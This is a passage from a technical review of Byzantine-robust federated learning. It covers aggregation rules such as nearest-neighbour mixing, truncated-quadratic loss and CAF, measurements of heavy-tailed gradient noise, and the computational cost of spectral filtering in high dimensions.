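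The theorem also gives no reason to take local steps. Progress depends on the number of rounds, T/H, so extra steps within a round don't speed up training, and the lasting error grows in proportion to H. Data and Diggavi attribute this to their weak assumptions. McMahan and colleagues showed that local steps do save rounds in practice, so the theorem's bound is too pessimistic for honest training as well as for training under attack.

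### Mixing each update with its neighbours

When clients hold different data, the median and Krum can give results far from the honest average even if few clients are corrupted. Suppose 49 honest clients send −1, another 49 send +1, and two corrupted clients also send +1. The honest average is 0, but the median is 1, at the edge of the honest reports. This is why the coefficients of these rules don't approach zero as corrupted clients become rare.

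Allouah and colleagues fix this in *Fixing by Mixing* with nearest-neighbour mixing (NNM). Before applying the rule, the server replaces each vector with the average of the n − f vectors closest to it, including the vector itself. In the example, n − f is 98. For a client at +1, the closest 98 are 51 vectors at +1 and 47 at −1, so its new value is 4/98 ≈ 0.04. For a client at −1, they are 49 of each, so its new value is 0. The median of the mixed values is 0.04.

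The proof uses a counting argument. Any two groups of n − f clients differ in at most f members, so the neighbours of an honest client are mostly honest too, and an outsider can only join them by being at least as close as the honest client it displaces. The spread of the mixed honest vectors, plus the squared distance by which mixing shifts their average, is therefore at most 8f/(n − f) times the original spread. It follows that a rule with coefficient κ has, after mixing, a coefficient of at most

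κ′ = (8f/(n − f)) · (κ + 1).

Bucketing also reduces the spread of the updates, but only on average over the random groups. Nearest-neighbor mixing (NNM) is deterministic, and its guarantee holds whenever the number of malicious clients, f, is less than half the total, n.

Mixing brings the simple rules to the right order, but the constants are too large for the bound to be very useful. The table lists κ before and after mixing for 100 clients.

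| Rule | f = 1 | f = 10 | f = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinate-wise median | 4.1 → 0.41 | 5.1 → 5.4 | 36 → 197 |
| Krum | 6.1 → 0.57 | 6.8 → 6.9 | 18 → 101 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.06 → 0.09 | 0.84 → 1.6 | 36 → 197 |
| Minimum for any rule | 0.01 | 0.125 | 2 |

With ten corrupted clients, mixing makes every one of these guarantees slightly or considerably worse. *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* gives the condition for an improvement as a corrupted fraction below κ/(8 + 9κ), which is always less than one ninth. The trimmed mean already has the right order without mixing, and Allouah and colleagues suspect that only an average-case analysis, rather than a worst-case one, could explain why mixing helps it in tests.

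### Dropping distant updates instead of clipping them

The truncated-quadratic rule reaches the optimal order without a mixing step. The server starts with an estimate v and a radius. It sums the differences xᵢ − v over the updates within that radius of v, divides by n, adds the result to v and repeats. Centered clipping shortens the distant differences instead of ignoring them, so distant updates from attackers still move v.

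The earlier example with four honest clients at −1, four at +1 and two corrupted clients shows the effect. When the corrupted pair is at 6 or anywhere farther out and the radius is set as the theory prescribes, clipping settles 0.58 from the honest mean. The truncated rule excludes the pair and settles at the honest mean, 0.

But if the attacker moves the pair closer, to 2.8, a truncated rule that starts from the plain average keeps everyone and returns 0.56, the same error that CAF made against this attack. The squared error of clipping is 1/3, which is exactly the minimum f/(n − 2f) times the honest variance of 1. Truncation therefore removes a bias that attackers can exploit from far away, but it doesn't improve on the worst case.

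The proven coefficient, measured against the trace, is

κ = 4ε / (1 − 2√(ε(1 − ε))).

For 100 clients it equals 0.05, 1.0 and 79 with 1, 10 and 40 corrupted clients. The proof covers any fraction below one half.

It also requires a radius calculated from the mean and variance of the honest updates, which the server doesn't know. The paper substitutes the median of each coordinate and the median distance from that median. Both estimates are zero in any coordinate where fewer than half the clients have a non-zero value, such as one for a word that few people type. The server then underestimates the spread of the honest updates and may exclude clients whose data are unusual.

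### CAF and the worst direction

All the rules in the last two subsections depend on the trace, G². For CAF, Allouah and colleagues prove a bound with G_cov² in its place. Clients send momentum, and after T rounds the expected squared gradient is at most a constant times

κG_cov² + σ̄√(L(ℓ₀ − ℓ*)/T) + L(ℓ₀ − ℓ*)/T,

with κ as given earlier for CAF. Without privacy noise, σ̄² is of order (κ + 1/(n − f))σ²/b, where σ² again limits the trace of the batch noise. Only the first term lasts. For strongly convex losses with curvature μ, the lasting excess loss is of order κG_cov²/μ.

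An error of order (f/n)G_cov² is the best possible. The impossibility example has a single parameter, so G and G_cov are equal and the lower bound applies to both.

How much CAF gains depends on the way in which clients differ. Suppose there are 90 honest clients.

- If they form two equal camps, all the disagreement lies along one line. G_cov equals G and CAF has no advantage.
- If they form ten equal groups whose gradients are all equally far apart, as might happen when each group's photos show only one of ten objects, G² is nine times G_cov².
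- If each client differs from the rest in a direction of its own, G² is 89 times G_cov².

The last case reaches the same limit as in a single round, the number of honest clients minus one. Allouah and colleagues compared CAF with other rules using ten honest clients, so the gain in the lasting term could not have exceeded a factor of 9.

The theorem also assumes that no data point produces a gradient longer than some constant c. This is convenient for privacy, where clients clip their gradients anyway. However, as Data and Diggavi note, it also limits how much clients can disagree, since two gradients of length at most c can't be more than 2c apart. The assumption fails even for a simple quadratic loss, whose gradient grows without limit.

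Islamov, Malinovsky and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust and Differentially Private Federated Optimization under Weaker Assumptions*, do without it. Their algorithm combines a robust rule with clipping and two layers of momentum, and its guarantee holds with high probability if the loss is smooth and the batch noise has light tails. In exchange, the result is weaker when clients also add privacy noise, because the lasting error then grows with the excess loss of the starting model as well as with the differences between clients.

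Islamov and colleagues also found that the published rate for DP-BREM, another method that combines privacy and robustness, contradicts the lower bound. They attribute the contradiction to DP-BREM's assumption that the clients' momentum vectors all come from the same distribution, which removes the difficulty of clients holding different data.

### When differences grow with the gradient

A fixed limit G is unrealistic. The two losses in the drift example, x²/2 and 9(x − 1)²/2, have gradients x and 9(x − 1). The gap between the gradients grows without bound as x increases, so no finite G holds for every model.

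A common weaker assumption lets clients disagree more when the average gradient is long. At every model, the average squared distance between the honest gradients and their average may be up to

G² + B²·(length of the average gradient)².

For example, the two losses satisfy this with G² = 2.25 and B² = 1. Gaucher and colleagues show that, under this condition, the squared error of a robust rule's gradient is at most κG² + κB²‖g‖², where g is the true gradient. If κB² is 1 or more, the attacker may be able to cancel the gradient completely, even when training is far from finished.

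Since κ is never below f/(n − 2f), keeping κB² below 1 requires

f/n < 1/(2 + B²).

The 2023 lower bound shows that this limit applies to every algorithm, not just those built on a robust average. The limit is one half when B = 0, one third when B² = 1, and one tenth when B² = 8.

Consider a parameter that affects only the predictions for one rare word. Of ten clients, six never use the word, so their losses don't depend on the parameter. Two clients have losses minimized at z, and the other two have otherwise identical losses minimized at −z. One of these pairs is corrupted, but the server cannot determine which, so its answer is off by at least z in one of the two cases, and the attacker can make z arbitrarily large. In both cases the honest clients satisfy the assumption with G = 0 and B² = 3, for which the limit is one fifth, exactly the fraction of clients corrupted here.

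More generally, if a parameter matters equally to a fraction q of the honest clients and not at all to the others, B² is (1 − q)/q and the limit is q/(1 + q). The attacker then needs only as many clients as there are honest clients to whom the parameter matters. If 1 percent of honest users type a word, an attacker with about 1 percent of all clients can control what the model learns about it. An aggregation rule with a breakdown point of one half may therefore fail to protect the parts of a model that serve a minority.

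The limit can be even lower, at μ/(2L), because B² can be as large as 2(L/μ − 1) when the average loss has curvature between μ and L and every client's loss is L-smooth. For L/μ = 100, this limit is 0.5%.

Known algorithms don't quite reach these limits. Gradient descent's lasting excess loss is guaranteed to be at most κG²/(μ(1 − κB²)) whenever κB² is below 1. With 10 corrupted clients out of 100, the trimmed mean meets this condition only if B² is below 1.2, although an ideal algorithm might tolerate any B² below 8. A rule from Gaucher and colleagues, related to centered clipping, raises the limit from 1.2 to 3.5.

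Faster training can reduce this tolerance. Gradient descent needs a number of rounds proportional to L/μ, while accelerated methods need only about √(L/μ). Gaucher and colleagues give an accelerated method with the same order of lasting error as gradient descent, but it requires κB² to be below roughly √(μ/L) instead of 1. If L/μ = 100, then in the worst case for B and ignoring constants, plain gradient descent tolerates one corrupted client in a hundred and the accelerated method tolerates one in a thousand.

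### Giving clients their own models

The impossibility argument applies when the server produces one model for all clients. If the best value is 5 for two honest clients and 0 for the others, a single value in between doesn't suit any of them very well, even without an attack.

*Byzantine-Robust Federated Representation Learning* (Toso, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) splits the model into two parts. All clients share the larger part, the representation, which turns an input such as an image into a short list of features. Each client keeps its own last layer, the head, which turns the features into a prediction. In each round, a client fits its head to one batch of its data, then uses a second batch to compute a gradient for the representation. The server applies a robust rule to these gradients only.

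This can remove the lasting disagreement. Suppose exam results depend on the same combination of pupils' characteristics at every school, but more strongly at some schools than at others. If the schools shared a single model, their updates would keep pushing the strength in different directions. If each school fits the strength for itself, then once the shared combination is right, no school's updates systematically change it. Toso and colleagues prove an error bound that has no term like κG², and every term in it shrinks with more rounds or with more data per client.

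The proof relies on strong assumptions. A single shared representation must fit every honest client, training must start close to it and stay close, and κ must be below a threshold. Clients must also fit their heads exactly and draw fresh data every round.

Even then, one of the remaining terms is of order κσ²p/m, where σ² is now the noise in the labels, m is the number of data points in a client's batch and p is the number of parameters in the representation. (Toso and colleagues call the dimension in this term the head's dimension, but define it as at least p.) For a representation with 400,000 parameters and batches of 500 points, p/m is 800, and adding clients doesn't reduce it. The theorem shows that data differences need not cause a permanent error, but not that the error is small for a deep network.

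Toso and colleagues also tested the method with 50 honest and 5 corrupted clients per round. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photos in ten classes, they gave each client examples from only two classes. Personal heads raised accuracy by 38 to 42 percentage points over a single robustly trained model, to about 88 percent. Much of this gain probably has nothing to do with attacks, because accuracy was measured on each client's own data. Someone who knew a client's two classes could score 50 percent by guessing, and the single model scored about 46 percent in some of the attacked runs.

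Two other tests used naturally occurring groups. The gain was 19 to 22 points for handwritten characters grouped by writer. Predictions of exam scores at 139 schools improved much less, with a squared error 3.5 to 17.7 percent lower than the single model's.

Clients may also fall into a few distinct types. Data and Diggavi describe an earlier approach that groups clients with similar data into clusters and trains a separate model for each cluster, so the results for similar data apply within each one. This approach is weak because an attacker can choose which cluster its clients join. Suppose 10 of 100 clients are corrupted and the 90 honest ones belong to five equal types. If the attacker sends all 10 corrupted clients to the same cluster, they make up 10 of its 28 members, or 36 percent. With ten equal types, they would be a majority, 10 of 19, and no robust rule could protect that cluster.

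## Measurements of honest updates in deep networks

The error bounds in the previous sections are multiples of the honest updates' variance, so they are useful only if that variance is moderate in real training. Most of the evidence comes from research on optimization rather than attacks. Researchers hold a model fixed, compute its gradient on many small batches from one dataset, and measure how much these gradients differ from the gradient on all the data. This variation is called gradient noise, and honest clients' updates vary in the same way if the clients hold similar data and report after one step.

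### What heavy tails would mean for a server

Any finite set of updates has a finite variance. When researchers say that gradient noise has infinite variance, they mean that the measured variance would keep growing with more samples, because occasionally a new sample outweighs all the earlier ones. They usually describe the noise with a tail index α, which is 2 for the normal distribution. When α is below 2, the probability of a deviation larger than t shrinks only like 1/t^α, and the variance is infinite.

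In a training round, heavy tails would mean that a few honest clients account for most of the variance. For a single coordinate and 100 clients with normal noise, the sum of the squared deviations is more than ten times the largest squared deviation. With a tail index of 1.2, the sum averages only about 2.5 times the largest, and adding clients doesn't change this. A filter would downweight those few honest clients first. CAF's guarantee would still hold, because it is stated in terms of the updates actually sent, but the bound would be large and vary sharply from round to round.

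### Estimates that pool the coordinates

Şimşekli, Sagun and Gürbüzbalaban (2019), in *A Tail-Index Analysis of Stochastic Gradient Noise in Deep Neural Networks*, argued that stochastic gradient noise is far from normal. Their estimator compares the typical size of a sum of K values with that of a single value. For independent values with tail index α, the ratio is K^(1/α), which is √K for normal noise. They applied the estimator to a single list containing every coordinate of every noise vector. Zhang and Lin (2026), in *Tight Complexity of Muon under Heavy-Tailed Noise*, used the same method on newer networks.

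| Source | Network | Estimated tail index |
|---|---|---|
| Şimşekli and colleagues | Fully connected, CIFAR-10 photos | 1.1–1.2 |
| Şimşekli and colleagues | AlexNet (convolutional), CIFAR photos | 1.0–1.1 |
| Zhang and Lin | CIFARNET (convolutional, 2 million parameters) | 1.12–1.25 |
| Zhang and Lin | Language model with 287 million parameters, attention matrices | near 2 |
| Zhang and Lin | Same model, output matrices of the feed-forward layers | 1.18–1.27 |

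Pooling coordinates can produce a low index even if none of them has heavy tails. This matters because most of these figures, taken literally, would rule out the bounded-variance assumption. Suppose the noise in each of 1,000 coordinates is normal, with a standard deviation of 1 in 999 of them and 100 in the last. About one value in a thousand in the pooled list is then roughly 30 standard deviations out, which resembles a very heavy tail. Correlation between coordinates can also lower the index. If K coordinates were always equal, their sum would be K times a single value, and the estimator would return 1 even for normal noise.

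Larger batches remove neither effect. This may be why Şimşekli and colleagues found that batch size barely changed their estimates, even though averaging over more examples should bring the noise closer to a normal distribution.

Xie, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Overlooked Structure of Stochastic Gradients*, tested the two readings separately. They computed gradients for 5,000 CIFAR-10 batches on an untrained LeNet, a small convolutional network with 62,006 parameters, without updating it. The values across the coordinates of a single gradient passed a test for a power law, a typical heavy-tailed shape, in 81.8 percent of batches. When they followed each coordinate across batches instead, no coordinate passed that test and 66.8 percent passed a test for normality. After training, 56.6 percent of the coordinates passed the normality test and still none passed the power-law test.

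The second comparison matters more for a server, which needs to know how much one client's gradient differs from another's. It weakens the claim that gradient noise has infinite variance in small image networks. Wu, Luo and colleagues (2021) had already argued in *Revisiting the Characteristics of Stochastic Gradient Noise and Dynamics* that the variance is finite and that apparent heavy tails come from batches that are too small. The comparison doesn't show that the noise is normal, however, since a third or more of the coordinates failed the normality test, and the pass rate stayed well below 95 percent even with batches of 1,000.

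The same objection applies to the 2026 figures. Zhang and Lin call their index descriptive. The gap between attention and feed-forward matrices may partly reflect how unevenly the noise is spread within each matrix.

### Language models

The evidence for heavy tails is stronger for language models. In *Why are Adaptive Methods Good for Attention Models?*, Zhang, Karimireddy and colleagues (2019) measured the length of the whole noise vector for each batch, which avoids the pooling problem. They compared BERT, an attention-based language model, with ResNet50, an image classifier. ResNet50's noise lengths clustered around their mean, and its estimated variance settled as they added samples. BERT's estimate had not settled even with nearly ten million samples. Zhang and colleagues point out that a variance too large to be useful causes the same trouble as an infinite one.

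The attention model had heavy-tailed noise on both Wikipedia text and random normal inputs, while a version without attention had it only on Wikipedia. Both the architecture and the data therefore affect the noise, and results for small image networks may not carry over to a phone keyboard's language model.

These BERT measurements describe the model before training. BERT's noise became more concentrated during training, whereas ResNet50's barely changed. The bounded-variance assumption is therefore least plausible for BERT at the start of training.

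More recent results support the same conclusion, though less directly. *Robust Langevin Sampling under State-Dependent Heavy-Tailed Noise with Applications to LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) examines the fine-tuning of Qwen3-4B, a language model with about four billion parameters, using a low-rank adapter. This method freezes the model and, for each chosen weight matrix, trains two thin matrices whose product is added to it. At five points in training, the lengths of the noise vectors closely matched a fitted heavy-tailed distribution.

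Hübler, Pethick and Sra (2026), in *Free Heavy-Tailed Lunch for Muon*, inferred the tail index α of the noise from how well different optimizers trained a 70-million-parameter model. The optimizers belong to a family indexed by a number r, and the paper's theory predicts that results improve until r reaches about α/(α − 1). Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, fell from 88.9 at r = 1 to 34.5 at r = 3 and then levelled off near 33, which fits α = 1.5. This is weak evidence about the noise, because an optimizer can do better for many reasons.

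### How the noise changes during training

No single limit σ² describes a whole run well. *Sign-Based Optimizers Are Effective Under Heavy-Tailed Noise* (2026) reports that when nanoGPT, a small language model, was trained on web text, the noise grew in proportion to the size of the gradient. Zhang and Lin found that the noise generally grew with the gradient but stayed nearly constant for some groups of parameters. For the Qwen3 adapter, the noise generally grew with the distance from the final adapter.

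These changes make it even harder to choose a filter's threshold. Lee and colleagues note that setting it in advance requires first training on clean data, which the server may not have.

The noise can shrink in absolute terms and still grow relative to the gradient. *OpenGNS* (Aach, Wang et al., 2026) reports this ratio, the gradient noise scale, for 433 training runs of models with 11 million to a billion parameters. It is the trace of the covariance of single-example gradients divided by the squared length of the full gradient. Aach, Wang and colleagues estimated it by comparing the gradients on individual processors with the average over all processors. A server could do the same with clients' gradients, although corrupted clients could distort the result.

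The scale rose as the loss fell, and models of different sizes had similar values at the same loss. The scale reached 0.5 to 1 million tokens in well-tuned language models, tens of thousands of images in image classifiers, and hundreds of images in image generators. Changing the learning rate by a factor of 8 or 16 shifted the measured scale by nearly a factor of ten.

Dividing the scale by a client's batch size gives the trace of the covariance of that client's noise, relative to the squared length of the gradient. If the scale is a million tokens and each client uses 10,000, the ratio is 100, so a client's noise is typically ten times as long as the gradient. With 10 corrupted clients out of 100, κ is 0.84, and the trimmed mean's error is guaranteed to be at most √(0.84 × 100) ≈ 9.2 times the length of the gradient. For CAF, the bound falls to about 0.97 times that length if the noise is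 spread as evenly across directions as 90 honest clients allow. Even in this best case for CAF, the guarantee doesn't rule out an attack that cancels almost the whole gradient late in training.

### Few directions or many

CAF's gain over the trimmed mean depends on the ratio of the covariance matrix's trace to its largest eigenvalue. Xie and colleagues measured the eigenvalues of the gradient covariance for LeNet and for a two-layer fully connected network. The kth largest eigenvalue was roughly the largest divided by k^s, with s between 1.26 and 1.43 for LeNet and about 0.87 for the fully connected network.

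Summing the first 1,000 terms of this formula gives a trace of about 3 to 4 times the top eigenvalue for LeNet and about 12 times for the fully connected network. These ratios are approximate because the few largest eigenvalues deviated slightly from the formula. With these ratios, the trimmed mean's error bound is about 1.7 to 2 times CAF's for LeNet and about 3.5 times CAF's for the fully connected network. With the same number of clients but noise of equal strength in a million directions, it was about 9.4 times CAF's.

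The filter's proven advantage is modest for these networks, but they come close to the favourable case of a small stable rank. If the stable rank is 4, the average of 90 honest gradients has an error of about 0.2 times the standard deviation along the noisiest direction. In the same units, CAF's bound on the error from the attack is 0.92.

The steep drop in the eigenvalues also leaves CAF vulnerable along low-variance directions. With s = 1.3, the variance along the 100th direction is only 1/400 of the largest. If a tenth of the clients push along that direction, they can shift the average by a third of the top direction's standard deviation before the variance there matches the top eigenvalue. This shift is more than six times the honest standard deviation in the 100th direction, and CAF would not detect it because it tracks only the largest variance. Xie and colleagues cite earlier work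 in which directions with little noise also had little curvature, and a small repeated bias does the most harm in those directions.

Both networks are tiny by current standards. Aach and colleagues recorded only the trace, so we can't tell from their much larger collection how much a filter would help with a language model.

### Clients with different data

The batches in these experiments came from a shared dataset, so the measurements don't include differences between clients' data. Simple calculations show how those differences behave, but they can't replace measurements on real clients.

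Label imbalance has a direct effect on the last layer of a classifier. For each class, the gradient of the bias term is the average predicted probability minus the share of the client's examples in that class. An untrained model with ten classes predicts about 0.1 for each. Suppose a fraction q of a client's examples belong to one class and the rest are evenly divided among the other nine. The squared distance between its ten bias gradients and those of a balanced client is

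(10/9)(q − 0.1)².

This is 0 for balanced data, 0.18 when half the examples are from one class, and 0.9 when all of them are. If equal numbers of clients specialize in each of the ten classes, they form the ten equal groups of the previous section, and a filter gains more than it does on LeNet's batch noise. The disagreement shrinks as the model learns to classify every client's examples correctly, provided the clients' labels don't conflict.

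As clients take more local steps, the effect of differences in their data grows faster than the effect of batch noise. Suppose each client has the loss (x − a)²/2, where a differs between clients, and starts at 0 with step size 0.01. After H steps, it has moved by a(1 − 0.99^H). Going from one step to 100 increases the standard deviation between clients about 63-fold, but the random part of the update grows only 6.6-fold because independent errors partly cancel. Measurements of batch noise are therefore a poor guide to the updates of clients that train for a long time before reporting.

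In low-rank adapters, swapping the columns of both thin matrices in the same way leaves their product unchanged, as Hu, Ding and colleagues (2026) point out in *LEAN*. Two clients with identical data can thus train equally good adapters whose matrices look completely different to the server. If one client sends columns b₁, b₂ and a₁, a₂ and the other sends them in the opposite order, averaging each matrix gives the product (b₁ + b₂)(a₁ + a₂)ᵀ/2 instead of b₁a₁ᵀ + b₂a₂ᵀ. A filter would measure a large variance among honest updates that has nothing to do with how the adapted models behave. Starting all clients from the same adapter and keeping local training short should reduce the problem.

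The server can avoid it by multiplying each client's matrices before combining them, but differences between clients' data can still make the average unstable. Hu and colleagues simulated islands whose birds were 88 percent one species, and trained rank-2 adapters on one island of each type per round. With no attacker, accuracy after averaging the products sometimes exceeded 80 percent and once fell below 60. This toy experiment, with a 3 × 3 weight matrix, measured accuracy but not the spread of the updates. The Qwen3 figures don't measure that spread either, because they describe batches rather than clients.

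### Clipping and momentum

Clipping shortens any update longer than a limit τ, so the trace of the clipped updates' covariance can't exceed τ², however heavy the original tails were. Clipped updates therefore always satisfy the bounded-variance assumption. But clipping introduces bias, because the average of the clipped updates generally differs from the average of the originals.

Zhang and colleagues quantify the trade-off. If the average of ‖g‖^α is at most M^α for some α between 1 and 2, then after clipping

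- the average squared length is at most M^α τ^(2−α);
- the bias is at most M^α / τ^(α−1).

For α = 1.5, quadrupling τ doubles the first limit and halves the second.

Suppose 1 percent of honest clients send 100 for some parameter and the rest send 0. The mean is 1 and the variance is 99. Clipping at 10 lowers the variance to 0.99 but also lowers the mean to 0.1. If a tenth of the clients are corrupted, the filter's error, of order σ√ε, falls from about 3.1 to 0.31, ignoring constants. Adding the bias of 0.9 brings the total to about 1.2, so clipping still reduces the worst-case error here. But it also removes most of the unusual clients' contribution to the mean, even when nobody attacks. Islamov and colleagues note that most analyses of private training neglect this bias, often by assuming that gradients are bounded or that clipping never takes effect.

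A fixed τ has the same problem as a fixed filter threshold. Zhang and colleagues adjust τ using a running estimate of the noise, because BERT's noise changes so much during training. A federated server that did this would need to keep corrupted clients from inflating the estimate.

Momentum reduces batch noise without clipping's bias, as long as the model changes slowly. With β = 0.9, it reduces the variance of independent, finite-variance noise to 1/19 of its original value, and the standard deviation to 23 percent. If the tail index really were 1.2, momentum would reduce the typical noise only to 59 percent, so heavy tails would weaken this defence as well. Momentum does not reduce the differences between clients' data, so they make up a growing share of the spread as the noise averages out.

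In the language-model example, if the variance is finite and clients have similar data, momentum would cut the trimmed mean's error bound from 9.2 to 2.1 times the gradient's norm. CAF's best case would fall from 0.97 to 0.22 times the norm, which is small enough to guarantee progress.

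## The cost of filtering vectors with millions of coordinates

In every pass, a spectral filter must find the direction in which the updates vary most. The textbook method is to build the covariance matrix of the updates and compute its eigenvectors, which is impossible in practice for even a small deep network. Researchers first worked around this by filtering each update in pieces, which weakens the guarantee. With a few hundred clients, a server need not do this, because it can find the same direction exactly without building the matrix.

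### A matrix with a trillion entries

For a model with d = 1,000,000 parameters, the covariance matrix has d² = 10¹² entries, which take up 4 terabytes at 4 bytes each. With n = 100 clients, computing the matrix takes nd² = 10¹⁴ operations, counting a multiplication and an addition as one. A full eigendecomposition then takes on the order of d³ = 10¹⁸. The server must repeat both steps in each pass, and Allouah and colleagues show that CAF needs at most 2f passes per round, where f is the number of corrupted clients. With 10 corrupted clients, the total is up to about 2 × 10¹⁹ operations per round, compared with 10⁸ for the plain average.

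Choudhary, Kolluri and Saxena (2023), in *Attacking Byzantine Robust Aggregation in High Dimensions*, estimate that one core of a desktop processor takes about 150 seconds to find the top eigenvector for d = 10,000. The time grows as d³, so for a million parameters the same core would need nearly five years per pass. The no-regret version is even slower because its number of passes also grows with d. Zhu and colleagues list its running time as roughly d⁴.

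### Filtering in blocks

Zhu and colleagues avoided the large matrix by chunking. They cut each layer of the network into blocks of 1,000 coordinates, filtered every block separately and joined the results. A block's covariance matrix has only a million entries, and its eigendecomposition takes about 10⁹ operations. A model with a million parameters has 1,000 blocks, so a pass over all of them takes about 10¹² operations, a millionth of the number needed for the full matrix.

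The loss in accuracy is easy to derive. Suppose the filter's error within a block is at most aσ√ε, where a is a constant and σ² limits the top eigenvalue of the honest updates' covariance. The blocks share no coordinates, so their squared errors add up. There are d/c blocks of length c, and the total error is at most

√((d/c) · a²σ²ε) = √(d/c) · aσ√ε.

A filter that handles whole updates has an error of at most aσ√ε under the same variance limit. Chunking therefore multiplies the bound by √(d/c), which is about 21 for the 431,080-parameter network on which Allouah and colleagues tested CAF and 1,000 for a network with a billion parameters. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge a loss of this kind, and Choudhary and colleagues confirmed in practice that the error of chunked filters grows with the square root of d.

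Block length determines where a chunked filter falls between the older rules and a true spectral filter. With blocks of length 1, it treats each coordinate separately, as the trimmed mean does. In general, its squared error is at most κ times the sum of the blocks' top eigenvalues. That sum is at least the top eigenvalue for the whole updates and at most the trace.

The factor of 21 is therefore a worst case that requires every block to be as noisy as the noisiest direction of the whole update. In LeNet, the trace was only about 3 to 4 times the top eigenvalue, so chunking could at most double the error bound if the server adjusted the filter to each block's variance. However, Zhu and colleagues used the same variance limit for every block, which lets an attacker do as much damage in a quiet block as in a noisy one.

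Chunking also raises the error bound less when there are few clients. For 90 honest clients whose noise has variance 1 in every direction, the formula from random matrix theory that Anderson and Phillips use gives a top eigenvalue of about 19 within a block of 1,000 coordinates and about 4,900 for all 431,080. The blocks' top eigenvalues add up to about 8,100, so chunking raises CAF's error bound by a factor of √(8,100/4,900) ≈ 1.3. The factor is small because, with so few clients, the bound for whole updates already depends heavily on d.

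Longer blocks reduce the loss but soon make training slow. Lee and colleagues report about 35 seconds per training step with blocks of 1,000 coordinates and 263 seconds with blocks of 5,000. The 5,000-coordinate blocks take 7.5 times as long and improve the worst-case bound by a factor of √5 ≈ 2.2.

### Inner products between clients

A hundred updates vary around their mean in at most 99 independent directions, however many coordinates they have. For n updates with d coordinates each, the server can therefore replace the d × d covariance matrix with an n × n matrix of inner products between the updates' deviations from the mean.

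Let X be the matrix with one row xᵢ − μ for each client, and suppose all clients have equal weight. The covariance matrix is XᵀX/n, and the small table is K = XXᵀ/n. If u is an eigenvector of K with eigenvalue λ, then

(XᵀX/n)(Xᵀu) = Xᵀ(XXᵀ/n)u = λXᵀu.

So Xᵀu is an eigenvector of the covariance matrix with the same eigenvalue, and the top eigenvalues of the two matrices are equal. The server doesn't even have to compute the long vector Xᵀu. If u has length 1, the score of client i is simply

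τᵢ = nλuᵢ².

Unequal weights only require rescaling the rows of X. The server also needs to compute the expensive part just once per round. Let G be the table of inner products ⟨xᵢ, xⱼ⟩ between the original updates, and let w be the vector of current weights, scaled to add up to 1. The inner product of two updates measured from the current mean is

Gᵢⱼ − (Gw)ᵢ − (Gw)ⱼ + wᵀGw.

Reweighting the clients changes w but not G, so each further pass costs only about n³ = 10⁶ operations. Computing G takes n²d = 10¹⁰ operations, about two billion times fewer than the textbook filter needs for the round. Apart from rounding, the answer is the same. (Rounding can matter if one client sends an enormous vector, so the server should discard absurdly long updates first or store G at high precision.)

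For 100 clients, chunking takes more computation than filtering whole updates and gives a weaker guarantee. Twenty passes over blocks of 1,000 coordinates take about 2 × 10¹³ operations, 2,000 times as many as computing the inner products between whole updates. Each block's 1,000 × 1,000 covariance matrix is also much larger than the 100 × 100 table of those inner products.

Blocks are still useful for saving memory. The inner product of two updates is the sum of the inner products of their blocks, so the server can read a few coordinates at a time, add up the small tables of inner products, and filter once at the end without losing accuracy. With a billion parameters, storage becomes a larger burden than computation. The arithmetic rises to 10¹³ operations, which is manageable, but 100 updates occupy 400 gigabytes, and the server has to read them twice, first for the inner products and then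 for the weighted average. A plain average needs only a running total of 4 gigabytes.

### The power method

Allouah and colleagues avoid the covariance matrix in a different way. Their faster version of CAF starts each pass with a random vector v and repeatedly replaces it with

Σcᵢ⟨v, xᵢ − μ⟩(xᵢ − μ),

rescaled to length 1. Apart from the scale, this is the covariance matrix multiplied by v, but the server needs only about 2nd operations to compute it.

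Each repetition scales v's component along each eigenvector in proportion to that eigenvector's eigenvalue, so v gradually turns toward the top eigenvector. If an attack creates a variance of 9.9 along one direction and the variance along all the others is at most 1, three repetitions increase v's component along the attack direction, relative to its other components, by a factor of at least 970. The method converges slowly when the two largest eigenvalues are almost equal, but then the filter can use either direction or a mixture of them, because both have close to the largest variance.

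About log d repetitions are enough, so the total number of operations is of order fnd log d. For a million parameters, 14 repetitions in each of 20 passes take about 6 × 10¹⁰ operations. Allouah and colleagues report that this version keeps CAF's guarantee up to constant factors. They used it on their network with 431,080 parameters, for which the covariance matrix alone would have taken about 740 gigabytes.

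The power method is clearly faster than computing the table of inner products only when the filter stops after a few passes. Each repetition of the power method takes about nd operations and the table takes about n²d, but the limit on the number of passes also grows with the number of clients. If a tenth of the clients are corrupted, the power method's total at that limit, fnd log d, equals 0.1n²d log d, which is about the same as n²d for a million parameters.

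### RandEigen

Lee and colleagues shorten the updates before looking for the top direction. Their algorithm, RandEigen, works as follows.

1. Draw a random matrix with d rows and k = log(d)/0.1² columns, and multiply each update by it. For a million coordinates, k is about 1,400.
2. Find the top eigenvector of the shortened updates by the power method.
3. Measure each client's distance from the mean along this direction, and remove the client with a probability equal to its distance divided by the largest one.
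4. Return to step 2 unless the top eigenvalue has changed by less than one part in 100,000 since the previous pass. Also stop after 2f passes, or once no more than (1 − 5ε)n clients remain.
5. Average the full-length updates of the remaining clients.

The first step relies on the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma. Each new coordinate is a random weighted sum of all the old ones, and with 1,400 new coordinates the squared length of a given vector typically changes by about 4 percent. This holds for vectors chosen without knowledge of the random matrix, so the server should draw the matrix after the updates arrive. The check in step 4 replaces the filter's preset variance threshold, so the server doesn't need to know σ², though it still needs ε.

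A filter needs more than accurate lengths for individual updates, because the direction of largest variance is a combination of all of them. Zuo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Dimensionality Reduction for Robust Federated Learning*, use a theorem that covers every combination at once. With probability at least 1 − p, all squared lengths change by at most a fraction δ if

k ≥ (18/δ²)(n + 2 log(2/p)).

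The required k grows with the number of clients and doesn't depend on d. For 100 clients, δ = 0.1 and p = 0.01, k is about 199,000. Zuo and colleagues use projections to speed up Krum and the geometric median. They compute the clients' weights from the short vectors and apply them to the full ones. The bound on the squared error then grows by a factor of at most (1 + δ)/(1 − δ).

The same argument applies to CAF, since its output is also a weighted average and its guarantee holds for any set of vectors. The constant of 18 is conservative. With 100 clients and k = 1,400, random matrix theory suggests that squared lengths will be between 0.54 and 1.6 times their original values. Running CAF on vectors with only 1,400 coordinates would therefore roughly triple the bound on its squared error.

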